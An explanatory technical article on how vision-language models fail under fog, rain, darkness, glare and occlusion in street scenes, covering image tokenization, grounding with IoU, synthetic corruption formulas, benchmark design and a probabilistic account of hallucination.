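# Reliability of vision-language models in complex urban scenes and adverse conditions

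## Answering questions about a street scene

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about the traffic in a photograph of a street. Its answers become less reliable under adverse conditions, meaning weather, lighting, occlusion (one thing blocking the view of another), crowding or camera faults that hide or distort what a scene contains. Researchers study how degraded images lead to wrong answers, how to test for these errors, and how to make models rely on what the image shows.

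AD²-Bench, a collection of difficult street scenes with questions and reference answers, includes a photograph of a rainy road on which a distant car is making a U-turn. In *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) print what four open models from 2024 and 2025 wrote about the key vehicle in the photograph. InternVL2.5 described a white car directly in front, a black car further ahead and a pedestrian crossing. InternVL3 described buildings and trees as no direct threat. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned distant cars, dark silhouettes against the wet road, "stationary or moving slowly". MiniCPM-o 2.6 reported a tram on the left travelling the same way as the camera car, but the photograph contains no tram. None of the four replies, as printed, mentions the U-turn, which is the only thing that will affect the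 driver according to the reference answer.

Wei and colleagues chose this example to show a failure, so it doesn't indicate how often the models fail, and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026. It does show two different errors on one picture, as most of the models left out the important detail and one added something that was not there.

### From pixels to words

A VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the encoder cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels on a side (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025) and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. Further layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of plain grey can reflect that the grey belongs to a car door. The connecting network then merges the vectors for each group of four neighbouring patches into a single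 vector, called a visual token.

Each token therefore covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and yields 1,024 tokens, as *VTCBench* (2025) calculates. The successor model, Qwen3-VL, uses patches of 16 pixels, so the same image becomes 784 tokens.

These tokens go into the language model's input next to the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for Qwen2.5-VL: the image vectors sit in the context like the vector of any other token. From there on the system works as a text generator. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor for each token. For a text of three tokens $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and an image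 whose visual tokens are $V$, that makes

$$P(w_1, w_2, w_3 \mid V) = P(w_1 \mid V)\; P(w_2 \mid V, w_1)\; P(w_3 \mid V, w_1, w_2).$$

Each word depends on the image and on all the words before it. Once a model has written "the tram", it is likely to continue with a phrase about where the tram is, whatever the picture contains. The formula does not guarantee that $V$ has much effect. If the visual tokens carry little usable information, the model chooses each word almost entirely from the earlier ones, and the sentence is just as fluent.

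The order of training also matters, because the language model learns from text which statements about streets are common before it receives any images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for Qwen3-VL. The engineers started with a trained vision encoder and a trained language model, froze both, and trained only the network connecting them on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens.

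A visual token is also fairly coarse. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) tested how much fine detail could be recovered from the final tokens of the encoder in Qwen3.8, a more recent model in which one token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Linear decoders captured less than half of the variation in a pattern once it repeated more than 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels. Finer detail may survive in a form that these decoders cannot read. In one example, the model counted three white stripes on a shoe that had four and spanned 63 pixels in the photograph. It counted four after the team enlarged the same photograph fourfold, which adds no information.

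A distant car 40 pixels wide would span little more than one such token, so the model has little detail to work with even before rain or darkness degrades the image.

### Evidence and grounding

The task in the U-turn case is visual question answering. The model receives an image $I$ and a question $q$ and must produce an answer $a$. In Vo's notation, it models $p(a \mid I, q)$. The visual evidence for an answer consists of the parts of the image that make that answer right and others wrong. For the U-turn, this is the small group of pixels showing the distant car and how it is turning. The rest of the photograph could change considerably without changing the correct answer.

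A hallucination is a statement about objects or attributes that the image does not contain, such as the tram. One possible source is the language prior, the answer a model would favour from the question alone. A model asked about vehicles on a city street could say "there is a car ahead" without receiving an image, and it would often be right. We cannot tell from the reply whether the tram came from such a prior or from a shape in the rain that resembled a tram.

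Grounding ties a statement to the image region that supports it, usually by a box or a point. It makes a claim checkable, because a person or a program can look at the region and see whether it holds a tram. The usual measure of a box is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box $B$ and the reference box $B^{\text{gt}}$ divided by their combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B^{\text{gt}}|}{|B \cup B^{\text{gt}}|}.$$

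Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the reference box around a distant car is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 800. The model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right and 5 too low. The overlap is 30 × 15 = 450, the combined area is 800 + 800 − 450 = 1,150, and the IoU is 450 / 1,150 = 0.39. The same error on a nearby car ten times as wide and ten times as high gives an IoU of 0.91. IoU therefore drops sharply with small errors on small objects, which are often the ones that matter in street scenes. The mean IoU over a whole test is called mIoU.

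Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, either in text only (a chain of thought) or with each step tied to a region of the image (a chain of evidence). Wei and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a crowd of cyclists, in which a model must say where two balloons are relative to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered confidently that the red balloon hangs from a bicycle and the white one lies on the road to its right. A model that Wei and colleagues had trained to give coordinates placed the red balloon in a box running from 867 to 881 pixels across and 410 to 427 down, and the white one from 824 to 837 across and 384 to 400 down. Smaller numbers mean further left and higher up, so this model correctly placed the white balloon above and to the left of the red one.

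Both answers read well, but only the second lets a reader check the relation by comparing numbers, and check the numbers by looking at two spots in the photograph. The boxes are about 14 pixels wide, half the width of the image patch covered by one Qwen2.5-VL token. A model can still draw a box around an empty patch of road and call it a tram, but a reader can see that mistake by looking at the photograph.

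### Who uses the answers

The most prominent example in driving is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM" that the company trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. The VLM is meant for rare scenes whose meaning the geometry does not capture. For example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The signal need not be a sentence, since *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists the VLM's internal vectors alongside semantics, rationales and text tokens.

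The VLM is also only one part of the driving system. A separate encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and another layer of software checks the planned path. The car may still detect a U-turn that the VLM's answer missed, so results from question-answering tests do not translate directly into crash risk.

Cities use the models at a slower pace and on other subjects. Stephen Goldsmith's *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* (Data-Smart City Solutions, 2026) reports that Cleveland mounted two side-facing cameras on a city car. By May 2026 its survey had covered about 158,000 parcels of land, work that would previously have taken 40 officers six months. Dallas put cameras on sanitation trucks to look for high weeds, graffiti and blighted buildings. Cleveland officials review the pictures before sending anyone to inspect. A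 review of flagged pictures can catch a reported pile of tyres that does not exist, but not a real pile that the system missed.

Vision-language models have more urban uses than these two. Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies in *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* and sorted them into seven categories, including object detection, land-use classification, navigation, traffic analysis and surveillance.

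### The photographs behind the tests

Test builders rarely take their own pictures. Five collections of road images recur:

- nuScenes has driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with camera, lidar and radar recordings.
- BDD100K has 100,000 dashboard-camera videos from American roads, in varied weather and at different hours.
- ACDC has street photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with matching views of the same places in clear conditions.
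- CODA has road scenes with unusual objects and other rare hazards.
- DAWN has traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

Wei and colleagues drew on all five for AD²-Bench and added pictures from the web. These photographs show real weather. Other test builders start with a clean image and use a formula to add a visual corruption, which is a degradation such as artificial fog.

### What a correct answer leaves open

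The simplest way to score a model is by accuracy, which gives one point if the final answer matches the reference and none otherwise. Suppose a test question is whether the driver should slow down in the U-turn photograph, and the correct answer is yes. Three models could each score a point by answering yes for different reasons. One detects the turning car. Another hallucinates a tram and classes it as a danger. The third detects only that the road is wet, and answers yes because slowing down is nearly always the advice on wet roads.

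Scores of zero are no easier to interpret. A model might have failed to locate the car, located it but thought it was parked, or recognised the U-turn but concluded that the car was too far away to matter. The first two are errors of perception, while the third is an error of reasoning from a correct observation. All three score zero, although they need different fixes.

Guessing also inflates accuracy. If a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing and picks uniformly at random among $m$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/m$. A score of 70% then corresponds to $k$ = 60% on a four-option test, but only 40% on a yes/no test. These estimates of $k$ are too high if a language prior makes the guesses more accurate than chance.

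Qwen2.5-VL's explanation helps only somewhat. It refers to dark cars in the distance. The turning car may have been one of them, with its motion wrongly identified, or the explanation may refer only to other cars. Without a box or point marking the cars, there is no way to tell.

Wei and colleagues describe a more informative check on a similar rainy scene, in which rain obscures a black sedan turning or crossing ahead. Unaided, Qwen2.5-VL listed irrelevant white cars at the roadside, and InternVL3 found no vehicles at all. After the researchers marked what mattered with points on the image, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right colour and direction of travel but still the wrong type of vehicle, and InternVL3 got most of its answer right. So the photograph contained enough evidence, and much of the failure was in finding it. However, the check covered only one picture and two models, and the markers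 revealed part of the answer by showing that there was something worth reporting.

An apparent perception error can arise in either the vision encoder or the language model. In a test on Qwen3.8, the AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small, clear shapes in a strip ten tokens wide and asked the model to count them. It was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, but never with more than ten. A simple classifier that read the same visual tokens recovered the correct count every time, so the encoder had kept the information and the language model had failed to use it. A crowded pavement in the rain is much messier than this test, but a wrong count of pedestrians does not by itself show that the encoder lost them.

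## What weather, darkness and occlusion do to the image

A vision encoder takes pixel values as input, which in an ordinary image run from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness) in each colour channel. Bad conditions change these numbers before the model receives them. Fog shrinks the differences between neighbouring values, rain and movement smear sharp edges, darkness adds noise, and glare or dirt hides whole regions of the image. In a crowd, every pixel may be accurate, but it is hard to tell where one person ends and the next begins.

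Researchers write some of these effects as formulas to apply them to clean photographs. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas for fog, motion blur, glare and lens occlusion. It follows the Unstructured Scene Benchmark, a driving test with 20 kinds of perturbation, and draws the strength of each effect at random from a fixed range. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) uses 15 corruptions, including camera faults such as lost frames and bit errors. In the formulas below, $I$ is the clean image and $I'$ the corrupted one.

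### Fog and contrast

Mammen and colleagues make fog by mixing the image with a pale, cloudy pattern:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha \cdot 255 \cdot M.$$

The mask $M$ is smoothed random noise with values from 0 to 1, and the opacity $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the mask value is 0.8, a dark coat with a pixel value of 50 becomes 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 255 × 0.8 = 142, and the road behind it, with a value of 100, becomes 162. Both are now light grey, and the difference between them has fallen from 50 to 20. The mask only sets how bright the haze is at each spot, while the loss of contrast depends on $\alpha$, which is the same across the whole image.

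Real fog works differently because its effect depends on distance. Droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into it. The usual physical description is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. The fraction $t$ of the original contrast survives, and it shrinks with every metre. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 metres corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.03 per metre. The table shows what happens in such fog to an initial contrast of 50.

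| Distance | Contrast left, scattering model | Contrast left, mask formula with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 37 | 20 |
| 30 m | 20 | 20 |
| 50 m | 11 | 20 |
| 100 m | 2.5 | 20 |

The mask formula treats everything in the street as if it were 30 metres away, so it makes a nearby car harder to see than it should be and a distant pedestrian much easier. A test built on it can't show whether a model loses distant objects while near ones stay clear, or whether it mistakes a road that disappears into fog for an empty one. I think these errors matter most to a driver.

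Some tests do use distance. *WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fed clean images and depth maps, which give the distance at each pixel, into separate generators for fog, rain and snow. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) also started from the scattering model and set two strengths to match visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres.

Thin fog is easy to miss because it leaves few traces. Wei and colleagues show how four models described one lightly fogged street. InternVL3 recognised the fog, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL called the scene overcast, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 called it clear and sunny.

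### Rain, movement and edges

For motion blur, Mammen and colleagues replace each pixel with the average of $k$ pixels in the same row, where $k$ is between 15 and 34. In symbols,

$$I' = I * K,$$

where $*$ stands for convolution (sliding a small grid of weights over the image) and the middle row of $K$ holds $k$ entries of $1/k$, with zeros elsewhere. Take a pole 5 pixels wide and 100 levels darker than the sky. With $k$ = 20 it becomes a smear 24 pixels wide that is at most 25 levels darker. A long horizontal edge, such as the roofline of a bus, hardly changes. The formula mostly damages vertical edges, which outline pedestrians, poles and the digits on signs.

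The kernel's blur resembles the blur from a turning car. When a car drives straight ahead, the blur spreads outward from the point it is heading towards, so the edges of the frame blur most and a car far ahead stays fairly sharp. The kernel's width is set in pixels, so the same setting blurs a small image more than a large one.

Rain is harder to express as a formula, and none of the four formulas covers it. Streaks cross the outlines of objects, drops on the lens bend light, and a wet road reflects lamps and cars, which adds edges that don't belong to any solid object. Du and colleagues model the build-up of streaks and vary their density.

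### Darkness and noise

A camera collects less light at night, and the photons that make up light arrive at random times. A pixel that collects $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. A coat 10% darker than the wall behind it stands out at 10,000 photons per pixel, but at 100 the difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel. Turning up the camera's gain amplifies this noise along with the rest of the image.

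Priyadershi and Frtunikj test darkness and noise separately. One condition multiplies all pixel values by 0.4, and four others add random noise with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70 levels. Darkening alone is fairly harmless, because values of 50 and 100 become 20 and 40, and brightening the image restores nearly all of the difference. But noise with a standard deviation of 30 obscures a difference of 20 more than one of 50. Since no condition combines darkness with noise, the test probably understates how hard a dark street is to interpret.

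Night also coincides with other difficulties, such as occlusion. In one of Wei and colleagues' photographs, several pedestrians stand on the far pavement of an intersection after dark, and a white car turning in front hides part of the group. Most of the models they tried reported no pedestrians. Wei and colleagues blame both the car and the low light, but one photograph isn't enough to separate their effects.

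### Glare, dirt and objects in the way

The glare formula adds a bright spot centred on a random point. For a pixel at distance $\rho$ from that point,

$$I' = \min\left(255,\; I + 255\,\alpha\, e^{-\rho^2/(2r^2)}\right).$$

The radius $r$ lies between 150 and 300 pixels and the intensity $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.5. The formula caps every result at 255. With midpoint values ($r$ = 225, $\alpha$ = 1.25), every pixel within about 150 pixels of the centre turns pure white, and no later processing can recover its original value. Further out, the formula adds nearly the same amount to neighbouring pixels, so the differences between them survive unless one reaches 255.

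Priyadershi and Frtunikj imitate sun glare by multiplying every pixel value by 1.6. Values above 159 then exceed the maximum of 255, so a white van and the pale sky behind it can merge into one white area while the darker parts of the street remain visible.

For dirt or water on the lens, Mammen and colleagues place two to four ellipses at random and replace what is inside them with a strongly blurred copy of the image:

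$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + \text{Blur}(I) \odot M.$$

Here $M$ is 1 inside the ellipses and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The average colour remains, as it would behind a drop of water, whereas mud would remove the colour too.

The white disc in the glare example is placed at random and covers about 5% of an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels. Most such discs will miss a particular small pedestrian, leaving a question about that pedestrian as easy as before. If average accuracy barely changes under glare, the model may be robust, or the glare may have missed the visual evidence in most images. Reporting accuracy separately for images where the glare covered the evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

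Unlike bad weather or darkness, occlusion by another object leaves the image itself intact. A parked van can hide a child in an image that is sharp and well lit. A check for blur or low contrast would not flag the image, and removing haze or noise would not reveal the child.

### Crowds

In a crowd, parts of each person are usually visible, but it is hard to tell which parts belong to whom. If two pedestrians each fill a box 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and one stands 8 pixels to the right of the other, their boxes have an IoU of 600 / 1,400 = 0.43, although they mark different people. Wei and colleagues therefore marked heavily overlapping targets with points instead of boxes, placing each point on a visible fragment.

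The token grid can also degrade small details that fall across its borders. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team slid a pattern 14 pixels across over the border between two visual tokens of Qwen3.8. The similarity between the token's features and those for the centred pattern fell from 1.00 to 0.68, and averaging the two neighbouring tokens raised it only to 0.80. When the team put three objects inside two tokens, the border cut through the middle one, which became 57% less distinct from its neighbours. The tests used clean artificial patterns, so rain or darkness did not cause the loss.

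### What resizing and patching take away

At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a wet road, needs about 38 metres to stop, so a pedestrian 30 to 50 metres away is close enough to matter. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tests models with simple questions about objects 5 to 50 metres away, such as which way a pedestrian is walking. The best small model averaged about 60% and people about 85%, though few people took part.

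An object's size in the image is its real size times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance. In a frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, is about 42 pixels tall and 12 wide. That is roughly 530 pixels in area, about half the 1,024 covered by a Qwen3.8 token, which is 32 by 32 pixels. The same pedestrian covers the area of about 1.4 tokens at 30 metres and 13 at 10 metres.

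That half token of area is usually split between tokens. The figure is taller than a token, so it spreads over two or three rows and shares every token with the road or wall behind it. These areas are not a hard limit on what the encoder can recognise, because it exchanges information between patches, but they do show how little of the input represents the figure.

Many systems also shrink the image before processing it. The original Qwen-VL resized every picture to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), while Qwen2-VL and its successors let the number of tokens grow with the image. Google's Gemma 3 still uses squares of 896 by 896 pixels and averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alpamayo R1, the driving model that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested, takes images of only 164,000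 to 197,000 pixels. The table compares the same pedestrian at 50 metres in three systems, assuming that each processes the whole frame at once.

| Model and input | Pedestrian after resizing | Area in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, original size | 12 × 42 pixels | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 896 × 896 | 7 × 42 pixels | 0.09 |
| Alpamayo R1, about 180,000 pixels | 4 × 15 pixels | 0.06 |

Shrinking an image by averaging every eight pixels into one reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or nearly three, so a grainy night image may lose less than it seems to. Adding noise before resizing rather than after can therefore change a test result considerably. Shrinking does not reduce the effect of fog in the same way, because the average of a low-contrast patch is still low in contrast.

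Wei and colleagues suspect that InternVL3 missed the black sedan in the rain because it splits an image into pieces and scales them to a fixed size. They also report that Qwen2.5-VL, which processes the whole image at a flexible resolution, located objects better than most other models. But the models also differ in their training, which could explain part of this difference. When reading text in images, the InternVL models did best and the MiniCPM models did badly, although both split the image. Wei and colleagues attribute that gap largely to training data.

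### Artificial weather and real photographs

The main advantage of degrading an image with a formula is that the tester has a matched clean copy. The street, the question and the reference answer stay the same, and only the degradation changes. If the tester also fixes the model's random choices, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj did, any change in the answer comes from the degradation. The tester can also raise the severity in steps on one image, as Du and colleagues did with light, moderate and heavy versions of each kind of weather.

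However, a strong corruption may erase the evidence for the reference answer, which describes the clean image. If white glare hides a pedestrian and the model replies "I cannot tell", the reply is correct for the image it received, but ordinary accuracy scoring counts it as an error.

Real photographs can capture wet reflections, headlights, dusk and a dirty lens all at once. Du and colleagues added 35,910 pairs of real images and queries to their 8,811 synthetic ones because synthesis misses effects such as uneven scattering and complicated occlusions. But real photographs usually lack a clean copy of the same scene. If a model scores lower on rainy pictures than on sunny ones, the rain may be responsible, or the rainy pictures may show busier streets. ACDC's matching clear views help, but the cars and people will have moved between the two photographs.

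Do models that cope well with artificial weather also cope well with the real kind? Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They trained all the models on clear street scenes, then compared each model's score on 15 artificial corruptions with its score on ACDC. Across models, the average artificial score and the real score had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match. For single conditions the picture was mixed:

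| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. The artificial fog is a cloud pattern without depth, much like the mask formula above. That may be part of the reason it predicts real fog so poorly, but the frost and snow effects also lack depth and did better. A correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well on both tests, and the size of the drop in performance may still differ. None of the models was a VLM. I would trust an average over many artificial corruptions to give a rough ranking of models, but would not use artificial fog alone to predict performance in real fog.

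### Grading severity

Wei and colleagues sorted the photographs in AD²-Bench into three bands, using how far away objects remain clear:

- **Light:** drizzle or thin fog, with distinct object boundaries even beyond 50 metres.
- **Moderate:** boundaries blur at 20 to 50 metres, and the weather partly hides road textures such as lane lines.
- **Severe:** visibility is under 20 metres, as in dense fog or a heavy snowstorm.

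The severe band is described as having a high signal-to-noise ratio, which must be an error for a low one. Experts assigned the bands by looking at each picture, so the distances are estimates. The scheme suits fog and snow better than night, when a lit sign 80 metres away can be clearer than a pedestrian in dark clothes 15 metres away.

Severity labels also vary between tests. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's "dense fog" has a visibility of about 100 metres, while the limit for Wei and colleagues' severe band is 20 metres. At a visibility of 20 metres, the scattering model leaves a pedestrian 30 metres away with about 1% of the original contrast, so a difference of 50 levels shrinks to about half a level, too small for a single pixel to record reliably. Wei and colleagues removed photographs whose content their experts could not recognise, so the severe band contains only scenes in which a person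 could still see enough to answer the questions.

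## How lost evidence becomes a wrong answer

When a model fails on an AD²-Bench photograph, it has missed or misused evidence that a person could still see. Wei and colleagues use a small probability model to describe how this happens. They intend it for diagnosing errors, not for describing what a VLM computes, but other researchers' experiments can check its predictions.

### A mixture over places to look

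The account treats each answer as coming from one object at a time. Let $\tilde I$ be the degraded image, $Q$ the question and $o$ an object or region that the VLM might focus on, with features $z_o$. The probability of an answer $A$ is then a weighted average over objects:

$$P(A \mid \tilde I, Q) = \sum_{o} P(A \mid z_o, Q)\; P(o \mid \tilde I, Q).$$

The factor $P(o \mid \tilde I, Q)$ is the share of the focus that falls on $o$, and $P(A \mid z_o, Q)$ measures how strongly the features of $o$ support the answer.

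If the question about the rainy U-turn photograph is whether any vehicle ahead requires braking, the distant turning car is a critical object. The cars parked at the roadside are irrelevant objects, which are easy to see but have no bearing on the question. The wet road and the sky are background. Wei and colleagues attribute distraction to irrelevant objects and hallucination to the background.

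The critical-evidence mass $\rho$ is the total share of the focus on critical objects. Let $p_{\text{crit}}$ be the average probability of the correct answer when the focus is on a critical object, and $p_{\text{non}}$ the same average for everything else. The sum then reduces to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \rho\, p_{\text{crit}} + (1-\rho)\, p_{\text{non}}.$$

If rain lowers the mass from $\rho_1$ to $\rho_2$, the probability of a correct answer changes by $(\rho_2-\rho_1)(p_{\text{crit}}-p_{\text{non}})$. The probability falls whenever critical objects support the correct answer more than the rest of the scene does. Wei and colleagues assume that they do, and that $p_{\text{crit}}$ and $p_{\text{non}}$ stay fixed while $\rho$ falls. Real rain probably lowers $p_{\text{crit}}$ too, because it blurs the turning car.

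### Unsure, then confidently wrong

Suppose the question has two possible answers, with $p_{\text{crit}}$ = 0.9 and $p_{\text{non}}$ = 0.2. Each tenth of the focus that shifts from critical to non-critical objects then lowers the probability of the correct answer by 7 percentage points. The table also gives the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty and ranges from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split between the two answers.

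| Critical-evidence mass ρ | P(correct) | Entropy | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits | correct |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 1.00 bits | wrong, narrowly |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.84 bits | wrong |

The wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one when $\rho$ falls below about 0.43. Losing more evidence after that makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. An entropy of about 0.8 bits could therefore mean that the model is probably right or that it is probably wrong.

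The reversal requires $p_{\text{non}}$ to be below one half, so that the rest of the scene favors the wrong answer. If $p_{\text{non}}$ were exactly 0.5, entropy would rise steadily to 1 bit and the model would end up guessing.

Wei and colleagues' general result about entropy is true by definition, because they define an "uncertainty-dominant" regime as a range in which entropy rises as $\rho$ falls, then conclude that entropy rises within it. Only measurement can show which images belong in that regime. *See Only When Needed* (2026) provides some evidence that hallucinations can occur while a model is still uncertain. In the deeper layers of the models it examined, words prone to hallucination, such as "traffic light", had markedly higher entropy than grounded ones, such as "man".

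### Falling back on the prior

Wei and colleagues also describe what happens when the image stops helping altogether. They suppose that a VLM compresses the scene into one summary vector, $z = \sum_o \omega_o z_o$, in which each weight $\omega_o$ is the share of the focus on that object. As the weights shift to distractors and background, $z$ carries less information about the answer. In the limit it is equally likely whatever the answer is, so $P(z \mid A, Q) = P(z \mid Q)$, and Bayes' rule gives

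$$P(A \mid z, Q) = \frac{P(z \mid A, Q)\,P(A \mid Q)}{P(z \mid Q)} = P(A \mid Q).$$

Only the language prior remains.

The same rule applies before this limit is reached. Suppose 1 distant car in 20 is making a U-turn, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. In clear weather, the image features might be 50 times as likely for a turning car as for one driving straight on. The odds become 50 to 19, a 72% chance of a turn. If rain cuts that factor from 50 to 2, the chance falls to about 10%. If the factor falls to 1, the chance returns to the prior 5%.

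A careful person would also guess "straight on" in such heavy rain and would be right 19 times out of 20. But a VLM may state the guess as an observation, and the one case in 20 where the guess is wrong is the one that matters to a driver.

Wei and colleagues identify this kind of hallucination by checking whether the most probable answer without the image has a higher probability than the correct answer has with the image. This check can raise a false alarm. For example, if the wrong answer to a yes/no question has a probability of 0.60 without the image and the correct answer has 0.55 with it, the check flags a hallucination even though the correct answer is the more probable one given the image. A sounder check would compare the probabilities of both answers given the same image.

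*Revisit What You See* (2025) compared a model's scores with and without the visual tokens at 190 points where the model had written a false object into a caption. The model scored the false objects above the real ones by a similar margin in both cases, so the image did little to correct the mistakes.

A degraded street image usually still shows something, even if only that it is night. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested driving questions in adverse weather. Many of them, such as whether to use headlights or slow down, would normally be answered "yes" at night. The answers suggested that models relied on this link between night and "yes" rather than on the weather in the picture. Altering the weather barely changed the answers of Moondream 2B, a small model. When evidence is lost, a model may therefore fall back on the usual answer for a night street. A test with the image removed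 would not fully reveal this, because it would also remove the signs that it is night.

### Looking in the wrong place, misreading the right one

Wei and colleagues separate two sources of instability using the law of total variance. Let $O$ be the object in focus and $Z$ the features that the model obtains, with everything conditional on the image and the question:

$$\text{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Z \mid O)\big]}_{\text{semantic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid O]\big)}_{\text{spatial ambiguity}}.$$

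Semantic uncertainty is the noise that remains when the focus stays on one object. Spatial ambiguity is how much the features change as the focus moves between objects.

For example, let $Z$ be a number that averages +1 for a turning car and −1 for a car driving straight on. If the focus is equally likely to land on either car and each reading has a variance of 0.2, the total variance is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. If the focus stays on the turning car but rain raises the variance of the reading to 1.2, the total variance is the same. A box around the turning car would help in the first case but not in the second, where the car itself is unreadable.

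Wei and colleagues' photographs include examples of both errors. When asked to count vehicles on a rainy street, Qwen2.5-VL attended to pedestrians, an example of spatial ambiguity. It also gave the wrong vehicle type for the black sedan, even with points as a guide, an example of semantic uncertainty.

However, low variance does not mean that an answer is right. A model that focuses on the same parked car every time has no spatial ambiguity, but it always misses the U-turn.

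Different kinds of degradation may also produce different errors. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), recognition held up relatively well in fog and suffered most from motion blur and defocus, probably because blur destroys fine detail. This pattern is more consistent with models misreading what is in the image than with their attending to the wrong part of it. Degraded images sometimes improved scores on reasoning tasks, which lost evidence alone does not explain.

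### Where attention goes

Attention comes closest to measuring $\rho$ directly. In each layer of a language model, every token draws information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. A map of the weights on the visual tokens shows which parts of the image the model drew on most directly.

Wei and colleagues print such maps for a tennis match and a grocery shop. On the clear pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's attention fell roughly on the racket and the doughnut the questions were about. When the researchers added artificial fog, the attention scattered to irrelevant objects. A model they had trained to locate evidence kept its attention on the relevant ones. These are a few chosen pictures, the foggy ones don't show streets, and the researchers give no estimate of $\rho$ with the maps.

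Other studies find similar patterns:

- *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about text in photographs. Attention narrowed to the relevant region in simple scenes but stayed dispersed in scenes with rich textures and colours, and the paper links this dispersion to errors.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, associate hallucination with attention that is spatially inconsistent across a layer's parallel attention units, called heads, and that fades from the image as the model writes.
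- *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports that the strength of attention to the image predicted which object words were hallucinations in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Models also give wrong answers while attending to the right place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images on which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In models from several families, the deeper layers gave each evidence token more attention than other visual tokens, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details in altered pictures, such as an animal with three legs, but still gave a wrong count.

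These results conflict less than they seem to, because a region can receive a lot of attention for its size but only a small share of the total. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports an example from a system that plans a car's path. The strip of road along a reference path filled 2.19% of the system's grid of image features and received 12.89% of the attention, nearly six times its share of the area. The other 87% of the attention went to the rest of the grid.

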